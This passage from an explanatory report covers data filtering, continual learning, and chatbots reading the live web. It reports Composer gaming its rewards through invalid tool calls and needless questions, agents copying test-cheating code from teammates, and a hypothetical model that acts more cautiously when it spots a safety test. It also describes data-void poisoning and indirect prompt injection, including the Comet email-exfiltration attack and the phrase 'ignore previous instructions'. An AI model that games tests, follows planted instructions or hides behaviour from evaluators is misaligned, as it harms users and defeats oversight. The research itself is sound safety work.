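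These numbers are much smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the tests were different. Learning to predict the wording of medical papers is probably much easier than learning enough to answer specialist questions about them.

### Filtering in protein models

The protein models that biologists use provide a test on real biological data. These models learn from sequences of amino acids much as language models learn from text, and companies and universities usually release their weights. In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues reported in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that they had trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights on data with and without viral proteins.

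Removing viral proteins from the training data mainly reduced performance on viral proteins, and the effect grew with model size. In one task, models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein and were scored on how closely the ranking matched laboratory results, where 1 is perfect agreement. Between the smallest and largest models, the score for viral proteins rose by 0.196 with the full data but by only 0.071 with the filtered data. For other proteins, the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231. Much of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that the unfiltered models had handled best.

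The effect was also cheap to reverse. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, and the most expensive case cost less than $80 in computing. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. But most of the sequences are already public, so an attacker would not have to produce new data.

With text, the data may be the main expense. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that even the long fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 to repeat. But the set of papers and test questions used in those runs reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to collect. Filtering therefore offers the most protection when the removed information is scarce. Anyone who can download the information can add it back through fine-tuning or, with a language model, paste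 it into the context.

### The same tools in a censor's hands

A filter that removes weapons research can just as easily remove political history. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI safety researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors. They do not want this research to stop, but they want the researchers to consider who else will use it.

In China, rules introduced in 2023 require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". Chinese companies reportedly begin by removing problematic material from training data and compiling lists of sensitive keywords, which resembles the first stage of the *Deep Ignorance* filter. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, has produced a "mainstream values corpus" of approved training text. Censorship can also affect models whose developers never intended it. Some Western models avoid sensitive subjects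 when people write to them in simplified Chinese, apparently because the available Chinese training text has already been censored.

Filtering is harder to misuse than other methods in one respect, because it requires control of pretraining, which few organisations can afford. A government or company with this control can suppress information more durably by filtering than by training a chatbot to refuse. Users may trick a chatbot that refuses to discuss a massacre into discussing it, but they cannot retrieve information about the massacre if the model never learned it. Ball and Hackemann recommend competition between models and better audits, so that people can compare answers and check what developers have done.

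The weakness that O'Brien and colleagues found would help users here, because a filtered model can still explain a banned article that someone pastes into its context. This works only if the state doesn't also control which articles that person can find.

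## Models that keep changing after release

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from its conversations on Twitter. Users got it to post racist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline within a day of its release. Tay produced some of the worst posts because users told it to repeat their words, which requires no learning. It still became the standard warning about letting the public train a chatbot.

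Developers still want systems that improve with use. Continual learning means lasting change in a deployed system through its use, and it can happen in the weights or in persistent memory. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, covers both with one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, *s* for what the system stores outside them, *e* for its experience, and *U* for the procedure that turns experience into changes. In a system with frozen weights, only *s* changes.

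### From occasional retraining to five-hour updates

Most chatbots change through periodic retraining. The developer collects feedback and new data, then trains, tests and releases a new version. The weights are frozen between releases, so telling a chatbot that it did well doesn't change them, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explained in January 2026. The article calls this a good thing for now, because hostile users could easily corrupt a model that updated itself after every reaction.

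Retraining a model on all its old data plus the new data is slow and expensive. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix *W*. LoRA replaces *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* is 4,096 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 4,096. The developer then trains 65,536 numbers for that layer instead of 16.8 million, and can recover the original model by removing *BA*. LoRA works better for small adjustments than for teaching a model large new skills.

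In 2026, Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, described a much faster cycle for updating Composer, its own coding model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the whole cycle takes about five hours. The editor records how people respond to Composer's work, and Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. Reinforcement learning then adjusts all the model's weights to make well-received behaviour more likely. Cursor tests the new checkpoint, including on its own benchmark, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

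Cursor updates the model quickly because users' reactions to an old checkpoint are a less reliable guide to improving the current one. It tries to train each version on conversations with that version. The rewards are noisy, so the company needs large batches of them to make progress.

Composer's weights do not change during a conversation, and people's reactions affect only later checkpoints. But someone who worked with Composer all day could use several versions of it, so Lemoine's description of LaMDA would fit it fairly well.

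To measure the benefit, Cursor gave different versions of Composer 1.5 to different users. With real-time training, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not give the starting rates, the number of users or the margins of error, so it is hard to know how much difference this made to users' work. All three figures measure what users notice quickly, so an edit with a hidden security flaw could stay in someone's code for months and count as a success.

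### How Composer gamed its rewards

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Composer did this in two ways.

The first involved tool calls, which Composer uses to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

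The second was harder to recognise as a fault. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so code it didn't write could not lower its score. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Cursor wants it to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function never penalised asking too many. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

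Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training than in simulation, but also easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users complain when their work doesn't get done. The researchers compare each attempted hack to a bug report.

The comparison is fair for faults that annoy users, but less so for faults they like, such as when a model flatters them or skips a tedious security check. Cursor also expects agents to work unsupervised for hours, which will make feedback rarer, though each piece will cover a finished job. Developers who train on live interactions have less control over the training examples, and a narrow set of bad examples can have broad effects, as the insecure-code experiments showed.

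### How small changes add up

Suppose each update lowered a model's refusal rate for dangerous requests by 0.1 percentage points. At one update every five hours, the model would receive 144 updates in 30 days, and its refusal rate would fall by about 14 points, for example from 95% to about 81%.

A test with 1,000 dangerous requests is too small to reliably detect a drop of 0.1 points between two versions of a model, because chance alone typically moves a score near 95% by about 0.7 points in either direction. Reliably detecting a drop that small would take several hundred thousand requests for each version.

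The fall depends on the updates all moving the rate in the same direction. If each update were equally likely to raise or lower the rate by 0.1 points, most of the changes would cancel out, and the typical net change after 144 updates would be 0.1 × √144, or 1.2 points. But a reward pushes the model in a consistent direction, as it did when Composer made fewer and fewer edits.

Developers can catch this kind of drift by comparing each new checkpoint with both the original release and the previous version. In the example, the gap from the original would reach two points after 20 updates, or about four days, and the 1,000-request test would probably detect it. These comparisons can only catch drift in behaviour that someone has thought to test.

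### Why a model can lose its refusals

Updating a model can also damage behaviour unrelated to the new material. In 1989, researchers found that a neural network trained on one task and then another could lose what it had learned from the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

A model with only two weights can show how new training undoes earlier learning. Suppose its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and it has learned to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, using *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 1. A developer now trains it to answer 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Because the second input is zero, training leaves *w*₂ unchanged and raises *w*₁ to 3. The model gets the new question right, but its answer to the old one is now 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would have answered both correctly, but the new data contained nothing to preserve the old answer.

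Models learn to refuse harmful requests, and that behaviour is stored in the same weights as everything else they learn. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) cites earlier work reporting that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, which may make refusal especially fragile. Fine-tuning on thousands of replies that start answering straight away could easily change how the model begins its own replies, even if every example is harmless.

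In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) measured how much safety a model loses when it is fine-tuned on new tasks, and tested ways to prevent this. They first trained Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, on 10,000 safety examples. Half were harmful requests paired with refusals, and half were harmless requests that only sounded dangerous. They then fine-tuned the model on school mathematics problems, film reviews or programming tasks, and counted how often it responded unsafely to harmful requests.

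| Method | After mathematics | After film reviews | After programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

Elastic weight consolidation estimates which weights matter most for the old behaviour and penalises changes to them. Dark experience replay instead keeps a small store of safety examples, together with the scores that the original model gave to each possible next token. During fine-tuning it minimises

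loss on the new task + λ × ‖current scores − stored scores‖²

where the second term uses the stored safety examples and λ sets how much it counts. In the two-weight example, this is like continuing to practise the old question while learning the new one.

The store contained only 250 examples for the mathematics task, equal to 5% of the new data. Dark experience replay lowered performance on the new tasks by one to three percentage points. When the researchers made one in ten of the new training examples harmful, models trained with replay gave unsafe responses to 2% to 6% of harmful requests, compared with 77% to 87% for models trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

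One method uses no stored safety examples and instead keeps the model's internal processing of the new data close to the original model's. It worked well when 10% of the mathematics data was harmful but failed at 20%, when the unsafe response rate rose from 2.7% to 55.6%.

Replay made the models more cautious in general. When one in ten examples was harmful, the replay models refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. The study used small, old models and only one round of fine-tuning after the safety training, whereas a product may go through hundreds of rounds.

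Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned two models on three tasks, programming, German summaries and science questions, in all six possible orders. Without protection, both models answered more harmful requests than before. The size of the increase depended on the order of the tasks, particularly on which came last. A safety test after one update is therefore a poor guide to how safe the model will be after three.

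They also distinguished between using replay to train the model on written examples of good responses and using it to make the model match the original model's scores. For Mistral, one of their two models, training on written examples cut the rate of harmful answers to 51.1 points below the original model's, but the model also refused 53.4 points more of the harmless requests in a difficult test. Matching the original's scores changed the two rates by only 5.4 and 5.1 points. This method preserves the original model's behavior, including its mistakes, so the resulting model is only as safe as the original.

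### Mistakes in persistent memory

Persistent memory lets a system change without training. Suppose a coding agent finds that a payments test keeps failing because of a fault in the test itself, so it writes a note to ignore that test. A programmer repairs the test the next day, but the note remains. A month later the agent breaks the payments code, the test correctly fails, and the agent reads the note and ignores the failure.

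An attacker could do this deliberately by getting a false note into the memory. If the agent saves a summary of a web page, text planted on that page can affect later conversations, where it looks like something the agent learned from its own work. If several agents share one memory, a single bad entry can reach them all.

Good evidence shows that outdated notes and beliefs cause trouble. In *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Asawa, Glaze and colleagues had agents answer 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. Its tables had obscure names, and some prices were in cents while others were in dollars. An agent that worked out these conventions could answer later questions with fewer searches. Halfway through, the researchers renamed tables and changed formats, so some of what the agent had learned became wrong. Across the benchmark, systems often stuck with early mistakes even after feedback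 that their answers were incorrect, and stored experience frequently worsened their performance.

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested whether undoing a visible change to an agent also undoes the change's effects on its memory. The agent in this small experiment had a file describing its character. The original version told it to be careful and acknowledge uncertainty, and an edited version told it to be decisive and brief. With the edited file in place, the agent had several conversations with users who rewarded speed and confidence, and it chose which conversations to store. Tallam then restored the original file but left the memory in place.

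A second model rated the agent's decisiveness on five workplace problems, such as whether to pay a suspicious invoice. The score was 2.0 for the original agent, 7.0 for the edited agent with its memories, and 5.4 after Tallam restored the file. That left (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0), or 68%, of the change in place.

The experiment shows that memories can outweigh a written description of how an agent should behave. It is weaker evidence that the memories preserved the effects of the edit, because Tallam did not test an agent that had the same conversations but kept the original file throughout. Memories of impatient users might have made that agent decisive too.

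### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work in teams often share a record of what each has done. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies how bad behaviour spreads through such a record when the models' weights stay the same. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Agents had instructions not to work around the tests and to report any problem they could not solve as specified. An honest agent submitted correct code or reported the fault, while a cheating agent wrote code that detected the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

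When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In one team experiment, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the record labelled as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The effect appeared in five of the six commercial models tested in the wider set of experiments. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid considers two explanations. Agents may treat the label as permission, or they may learn a working method from the teammate's code. Both probably matter. Copying of the same code fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw those cheats still cheated. Rejected work may therefore keep spreading if a team leaves it in its shared record.

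A teammate's warning about the faulty test worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the earlier cheat was unlabeled in the record, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted.

In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

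Two of the experiments tested whether the habit carried over to new work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to another problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be chance. This suggests that much of the effect depended on the full conversation and was lost in a short set of notes. A memory that stored the cheating code might carry over more of the effect. Vaid leaves open what happens if accepted cheats enter a shared memory or the training data for later models.

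All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The study is therefore better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it would start in a real company.

### Whether tests before release go out of date

Safety testing usually assumes that people will use the same model that the testers examined. For example, a government institute may test a model and report on it before the developer releases it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that continual learning undermines this assumption. If the model's weights keep changing after release, the report describes a version that people no longer use.

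The article illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot, which passes its tests and then learns from its users, none of whom attack it. It gets better at exploiting software flaws because security researchers discuss them with it. Other users object when it refuses a request, and most of them have honest reasons, so it learns that giving in usually satisfies them. It may also learn to recognise the style of a safety test and behave more cautiously during one.

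These scenarios are hypothetical, but parts of them have happened. Alssum and colleagues found that harmless training data can remove a model's refusals. Composer's rewards made it edit less often, which its developers had not intended. It is less clear how fast refusals would change in a commercial product that learns from users, because developers have published little about this.

The article treats memory as a smaller problem than changes to the weights, because an operator can delete a harmful document but cannot reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Yet memory can also make a test out of date. An agent with six months of notes may act differently from the new agent that testers examined. Testers could give a new agent invented notes, but months of real entries that build on one another would be hard to imitate. Vaid's agents changed their behaviour after reading a single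 shared file, which a test of each agent alone would have missed. A system that learns in use could also acquire knowledge that its developers had filtered out of pretraining.

One safeguard is to test every update, as Cursor already does. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes companies that build such tests into the update process. When an agent fails, these companies can turn the failure into a test that every later version must pass.

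Testing every update is practical with automated tests that finish in an hour or two. It is much harder with the tests that matter most for severe risks, such as having biologists try to get a model's help with a weapon, which no one can repeat every five hours. A developer could run the fast tests on every update and the slow ones at intervals, but it would need to know how much a model can safely change between slow tests.

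The Oxford article proposes drift bounds. A developer would measure how much the model had changed since it was tested, and would have to test it again once the change passed a limit. Choosing what to measure is difficult, because a small change in the weights can greatly affect how the model handles rare requests, while a large change may hardly matter.

One option is to monitor the parts of the model that produce refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested a simple version of this idea by calculating a "refusal direction", which is the model's average internal activity on harmful requests minus its average activity on harmless ones. In earlier work, removing this direction from a model had almost stopped it refusing. After fine-tuning, however, the direction was a poor guide to behaviour. Training on written refusals turned it further from its original position than training to match the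 original model's scores, yet the model trained on written refusals answered fewer harmful requests. In their Llama model, most refusals survived even when they removed the direction. A monitor that watched only this direction could therefore raise false alarms. The Oxford article itself says that good enough tools for tracking such changes don't exist yet.

Developers can also undo an update if they keep the earlier checkpoints. Suppose one of the 144 updates in a month introduced a clear fault that stayed in every later version. Testing the middle checkpoint shows which half of the month contains the bad update, and repeating this within that half finds it in at most eight tests. Gradual drift is harder to undo because no single update caused it. Going back to an older checkpoint also removes every later improvement.

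Memories in plain text are easier to check than weights. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that better notes and longer contexts will make continual learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027 without any theoretical breakthrough. If so, much of what agents learn could stay in files that people can read, edit and delete.

Tallam offers a formula for how hard each part of an agent is to govern:

difficulty = (speed of change × influence × (1 − reversibility)) / (visibility + 0.05)

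With illustrative values between 0 and 1, memory scores 0.61, changeable weights score 0.90, and the agent's description of itself scores only 0.02. Tallam chose the values by judgement, so the scores are not measurements. They still illustrate the sensible point that someone can read a note in memory without knowing how much it will affect the agent's decisions.

Frequent updates also have a safety benefit, because developers can correct mistakes sooner. A frozen model that gives dangerous advice will keep giving it until the next release, unless the developer blocks it some other way. Cursor could in principle find a fault in the morning and ship a correction by evening. But frequent updates can introduce new faults just as quickly, so the benefit depends on how good the tests are. The tests need to cover the whole system that people use, including its memory and any shared records.

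The Oxford article also points out that if conversations from repeated testing enter the training data, the model may learn to pass the tests without becoming any safer. A developer can exclude its own tests from the data, but it can't easily exclude tests by outsiders who pose as ordinary users, which are often the most trustworthy.

### How well current systems learn in use

How much these risks matter depends partly on how much systems learn after release. Two benchmarks from 2026 suggest they still learn rather poorly.

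Asawa and colleagues designed theirs to separate learning from general ability. They ran each system twice, once with access to its earlier experience and once with a fresh start for every problem, and calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.40 out of 1 without experience and 0.55 with it has achieved 25% of the possible improvement. The tasks came from six areas, including software engineering, disease forecasting and poker. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its full history in the context, had the highest average gain, at 25.4%.

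Keeping the full history did better than most of the systems built to manage memory. When the same model kept a notepad instead, its gain fell to 18.2%. ACE, a system that maintains a written playbook, cost the most to run and gained only 8.6%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, the notepad did better than the full history, gaining 9.4% against 6.2%. With GPT-5.4, a memory system called Mem0 gained 20.2%, almost the same as the 20.1% from keeping the full history, although Mem0's overall score was lower. The sequences contained only tens of problems, so a full history usually fitted in the context. Dedicated memory systems may be more useful over months of work.

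*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October, uses longer professional assignments. It has 120 tasks, each with five levels, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. The later levels reuse files, methods and preferences from earlier ones. In one example, an agent compares two versions of a processor design, then diagnoses a fault in it, and eventually writes a notice for customers. The best of 17 combinations of model and scaffold was Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. With feedback and a second attempt at each level, it passed 47.67% of all levels and completed 23.3% of the tasks.

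These low scores don't show how much the agent learned. An agent that never learned anything but had a 75% chance of passing each level would complete 0.75⁵, or about 24%, of the tasks. It would pass about 46% of all levels, counting those it never reached as failures, as the benchmark does. Both figures are close to the real agent's scores. That agent may have learned enough to offset the greater difficulty of later levels, or it may have learned little. According to the paper, measuring the contribution of stored knowledge would require another run with the agent's memory cleared before each task.

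Both benchmarks tested systems with frozen weights, like the chatbots most people use. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* says that no frontier model can learn by updating its weights during use. No leading laboratory appears to have announced a general-purpose chatbot that does so by December 2026. Composer is the clearest public example of frequent updates from user data, but it is a specialised coding model and changes in batches. Google has published a research design called Titans, in which the main model stays frozen while a small memory module updates its own weights when it encounters something surprising.

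Laboratories have a strong reason to go further. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, estimates that running models for users takes 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computing power and currently does little to improve them. It argues that real work reveals information developers cannot reproduce in a simulation, such as how a particular company operates and which mistakes a model tends to make there. It also describes the opposing view, that a large enough context could hold six months of experience at a job and make weight updates unnecessary.

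## Risks from reading live web content

A chatbot that reads live web pages can change its answer when somebody publishes a new page, even if the model's weights are frozen. A retrieved page does not have to pass the filters that developers apply to a training corpus. The model may repeat false information from the page or follow instructions written in it.

### One query, step by step

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who asks a chatbot whether a supplement called Ulvexa is safe for a child. A fraudster has invented the name, praised the product in a parents' forum and published a few pages about it.

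The model first turns the question into search queries, so the parent's wording matters. A general question about supplements for children would return pages on well-known products, while a search for "Ulvexa" can only return what the fraudster wrote. Researchers call a topic with little or no reliable coverage a data void.

A search engine then ranks the pages it finds. In a data void, a bad page can rank high because it competes with few good ones. *SWARM* (2026), a dataset of search results labelled for Russian propaganda, cites research showing that pro-Kremlin operations have used such gaps to push their sites up the rankings. Marc Faddoul of AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit that audits algorithms, told NewsGuard that press coverage of the Pravda network may also have raised its sites in search results, since search engines treat links as a sign of importance.

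Next, the scaffold places text from the top pages in the model's context, often after stripping out the layout. Someone looking at search results might notice that every link leads to an unfamiliar blog, but a chatbot's fluent answer hides this. Stripping the layout can also turn hidden text, such as white letters on a white background, into ordinary text.

Finally, the model writes an answer with citations, but the cited sources may not support the answer. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a study of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. About one in nine factual claims had no support in the cited sources. Only a small fraction of the unsupported claims were fabrications, and Google said its summaries sometimes draw on several pages.

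A cited source can contradict the answer. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) describes a case in which NewsGuard asked Claude about a false report that 450 Ukrainians die each month crossing the Tisza river to avoid military service. Claude confirmed the figure and linked to an article from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, but the article gave a total of 45 deaths.

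### How often chatbots repeat false claims

NewsGuard regularly tests leading chatbots on ten false claims in the news. For each claim, it writes a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a request written as if by someone who wants to spread it. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), the latest edition with a freely published rate, found that 11 chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026.

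These rates vary a lot between editions. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reported that the share of responses that repeated a false claim or gave no answer fell from 40% in June 2025 to 25% in July. Each edition tests only ten claims, so one or two difficult ones can change the overall rate.

Scores for individual chatbots are even less certain. Euronews (2025) listed the results for August 2025, which ranged from 10% for Claude and 17% for Gemini to 40% for ChatGPT and 57% for Inflection's Pi. Each score is based on 30 answers, from three prompts on each of ten claims. Even if those answers were independent, a score of 35% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. The gap between Claude and Pi is therefore probably real, but the gap between ChatGPT's 40% and the roughly 35% for Microsoft's Copilot could easily be due to chance.

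The requests from would-be propagandists also raise the headline rate, but writing a false article on request is a different problem from misleading a reader. Unpublished NewsGuard figures obtained by DW show that neutral and leading questions produced false answers about 16% of the time, which is the more relevant rate for ordinary users.

Alyukov and colleagues made other criticisms of NewsGuard's March 2025 audit in their paper *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They noted that NewsGuard had not published its full set of prompts or its scoring rules, and said it had counted some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that endorsed it. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells its data to technology companies.

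Their own test was small too, with 13 prompts producing 416 answers. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites, only four used them to support a false claim. But about a third of the others presented the sites' claims among "conflicting reports", which still makes a fabricated story seem more credible than it is.

In NewsGuard's April 2026 audit, Claude repeated pro-Kremlin claims in three of 20 answers to neutral and leading questions, citing Russian state-affiliated media each time. In seven earlier audits, it had cited such sources in 4% of answers to similar questions. Marchl and colleagues call this a sharp increase. With only 20 answers, the increase is plausible but far from certain, because three or more such answers would turn up about 4% of the time even if the true rate were still 4%.

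In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots with ordinary search engines, which the regular audits don't do. They put the same 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran to six chatbots and to the search engines. Half the questions were neutral and half were leading. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time, and they left a story unchallenged less often than the search engines did. A search engine counted as failing when every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically.

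The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Google's summaries usually debunked the stories, but Microsoft Bing's usually did not. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context. Some did, but not always where a reader would find it. NPR describes a Meta AI answer that presented a fake report attributed to the French magazine *Le Point* as genuine, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that Meta AI had found no official confirmation.

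Chatbots do much better when good coverage exists. Lawfare reports that when NewsGuard asked about the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, every leading chatbot except DeepSeek correctly called it a Russian atrocity. But good coverage is not always enough. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it published articles correcting them.

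### What one new page can do

Audits of existing propaganda cannot show what would have happened without it, so Guerra and colleagues created 56 data voids and published one web page for each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the topics.

Content from the new page, or a link to it, appeared in 31% of answers. The figure was 42.3% for pages on established sites or on new sites that the researchers had manually submitted to search engines, so the rate must have been much lower for pages on new sites that search engines had to discover themselves. An attacker still has to get a page into the search index, which takes some money or effort, but does not need a network of hundreds of sites.

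The researchers counted any appearance of the planted content as a success, even if the chatbot warned the user about it. Only 26.8% of the content that chatbots used or cited came with a warning. Together, the figures imply that about 22% of all answers used the planted content without a warning.

Sceptical wording helped only slightly, and the study found no large difference between the three chatbots. Asking a chatbot to search more broadly and include newer sources made the results worse, which makes sense when the newest source is the planted one. The researchers also tested page features that seem to attract citations, including statistics, an early summary, links to sources and safety advice. Honest reference pages also have these features, so the features are a poor guide to which pages a model should trust.

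All the questions included terms that an attacker would have encouraged people to search for, so the study shows what happens when somebody asks about Ulvexa, but not how many people would ask.

### Whether search makes answers safer

Adding search seems to have made chatbots both more informative and more often wrong. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares audits from August 2024 and August 2025. The share of answers repeating a false claim rose from 18% to 35%, while the share giving no answer fell from 31% to zero. The remaining answers debunked the claim, so their share must have risen from 51% to 65%.

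Chatbots both corrected and repeated more false claims because they stopped declining to answer. Among the questions they answered, the share of responses repeating a false claim rose from 26% to 35%, which is smaller than the headline increase. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of search, because the models changed in other ways over the year and the claims were different.

Retrieval can also make models less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025), An, Zhang and Dredze asked 11 models thousands of harmful questions with and without retrieved documents. Many of the models gave more unsafe answers with the documents. For Llama 3 8B, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. The effect appeared even when the retrieved text was harmless. Perhaps the models' refusal training used mostly short questions and included nothing like a long context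 full of reference material.

Search can give a model information that its developers deliberately left out of training. Models trained without weapons-related biology could use the missing facts when those facts appeared in their context. Search can also correct outdated facts that a model learned in training. Whether it makes a system safer depends on the question and on what is available to retrieve.

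One simple fix is to ask a chatbot to look again at the evidence and sources. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert who helped NPR interpret its results, recommends this and finds that it usually improves the answer. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines warn users, and any chatbot using the results, when a query falls into a data void. Publishers can also fill these voids with fact-checking articles. NPR cites research by Morgan Wack and others suggesting that such articles may help models a great deal once they enter the training data, at which point the correction is in the weights and no longer depends on search rankings.

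### Why a model may follow instructions on a page

A web page can mislead a model with false claims about Ulvexa, or it can contain text telling the model to recommend Ulvexa whatever the user asked. The second method is an indirect prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in content it reads as though they came from its user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) first set out the attack and showed that text on a web page could make Microsoft's Bing Chat try to get personal details out of its user.

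Older software can reliably prevent similar attacks by keeping commands separate from data. A program can send a database a command through one channel and a customer's name through another, and the database will never run the name as a command, whatever characters it contains. A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the retrieved page through a single channel, as one sequence of tokens in its context, and predicts what comes next from all of it.

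Developers put markers around each part of a model's input and train the model to give the user's request priority. This training produces a strong tendency to do so, but a cleverly written page can sometimes overcome it.

A rule to ignore every instruction in retrieved text would not work. If someone asks an agent to install a program using the steps on a website, the agent has to follow those steps. The same instructions could be an attack if the agent were doing a different task.

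In August 2025, researchers at the browser maker Brave published an attack on Comet, a Perplexity browser with a built-in agent. They hid instructions in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the agent instead looked up the user's email address, fetched a one-time login code from their inbox and posted both where the attacker could read them. Perplexity changed the browser, but Brave reported that the first fix was incomplete.

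Real attackers are trying methods similar to the one these researchers demonstrated. VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* summarises a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 found hidden instructions on live websites aimed at AI systems that summarise pages or check adverts for policy violations.

### How common such text is

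In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for nearly 4,000 known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, which left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

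One of the most common templates told AI systems to return random numbers. Others tried to keep a site's content out of AI systems, reveal whether a visitor was a bot, or improve someone's reputation. Most of the instructions were not attempts at theft. When further examples from two other search services were included, 54 templates accounted for 95% of all cases.

The count could be too low or too high. It misses injections in other languages or with unusual wording, so the researchers call it a lower bound. trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026) repeats this caution. But about half of the injections were in headers, technical information that a server sends along with a page, and a scaffold that passes on only the page's text would never put them in the model's context.

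Google ran a similar scan and found mostly pranks, attempts at self-promotion and requests for AI systems to stay away. One page contained text meant to lure agents to another page that never finished loading. The few malicious examples, such as commands to delete a user's files, looked like experiments and seemed unlikely to work. However, Google found 32% more malicious text in February 2026 than in November 2025, though it gave no totals. Neither scan covered most social media or private email, where an attacker can choose the victim.

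Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections they had found on 13 models, asking each model to summarise the page. The models followed the injected instruction 3.9% of the time when they received plain text and 1.1% of the time when they received the page's HTML, presumably because the code showed that the text was hidden. Part of that difference came from errors, since the HTML was often too long for the smaller models and 20% of those runs failed. Small models were the most vulnerable, following the instruction 8% of the time on plain text.

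Recognising an attack did not always stop it. In six cases, a model pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

### Success rates against the newest models

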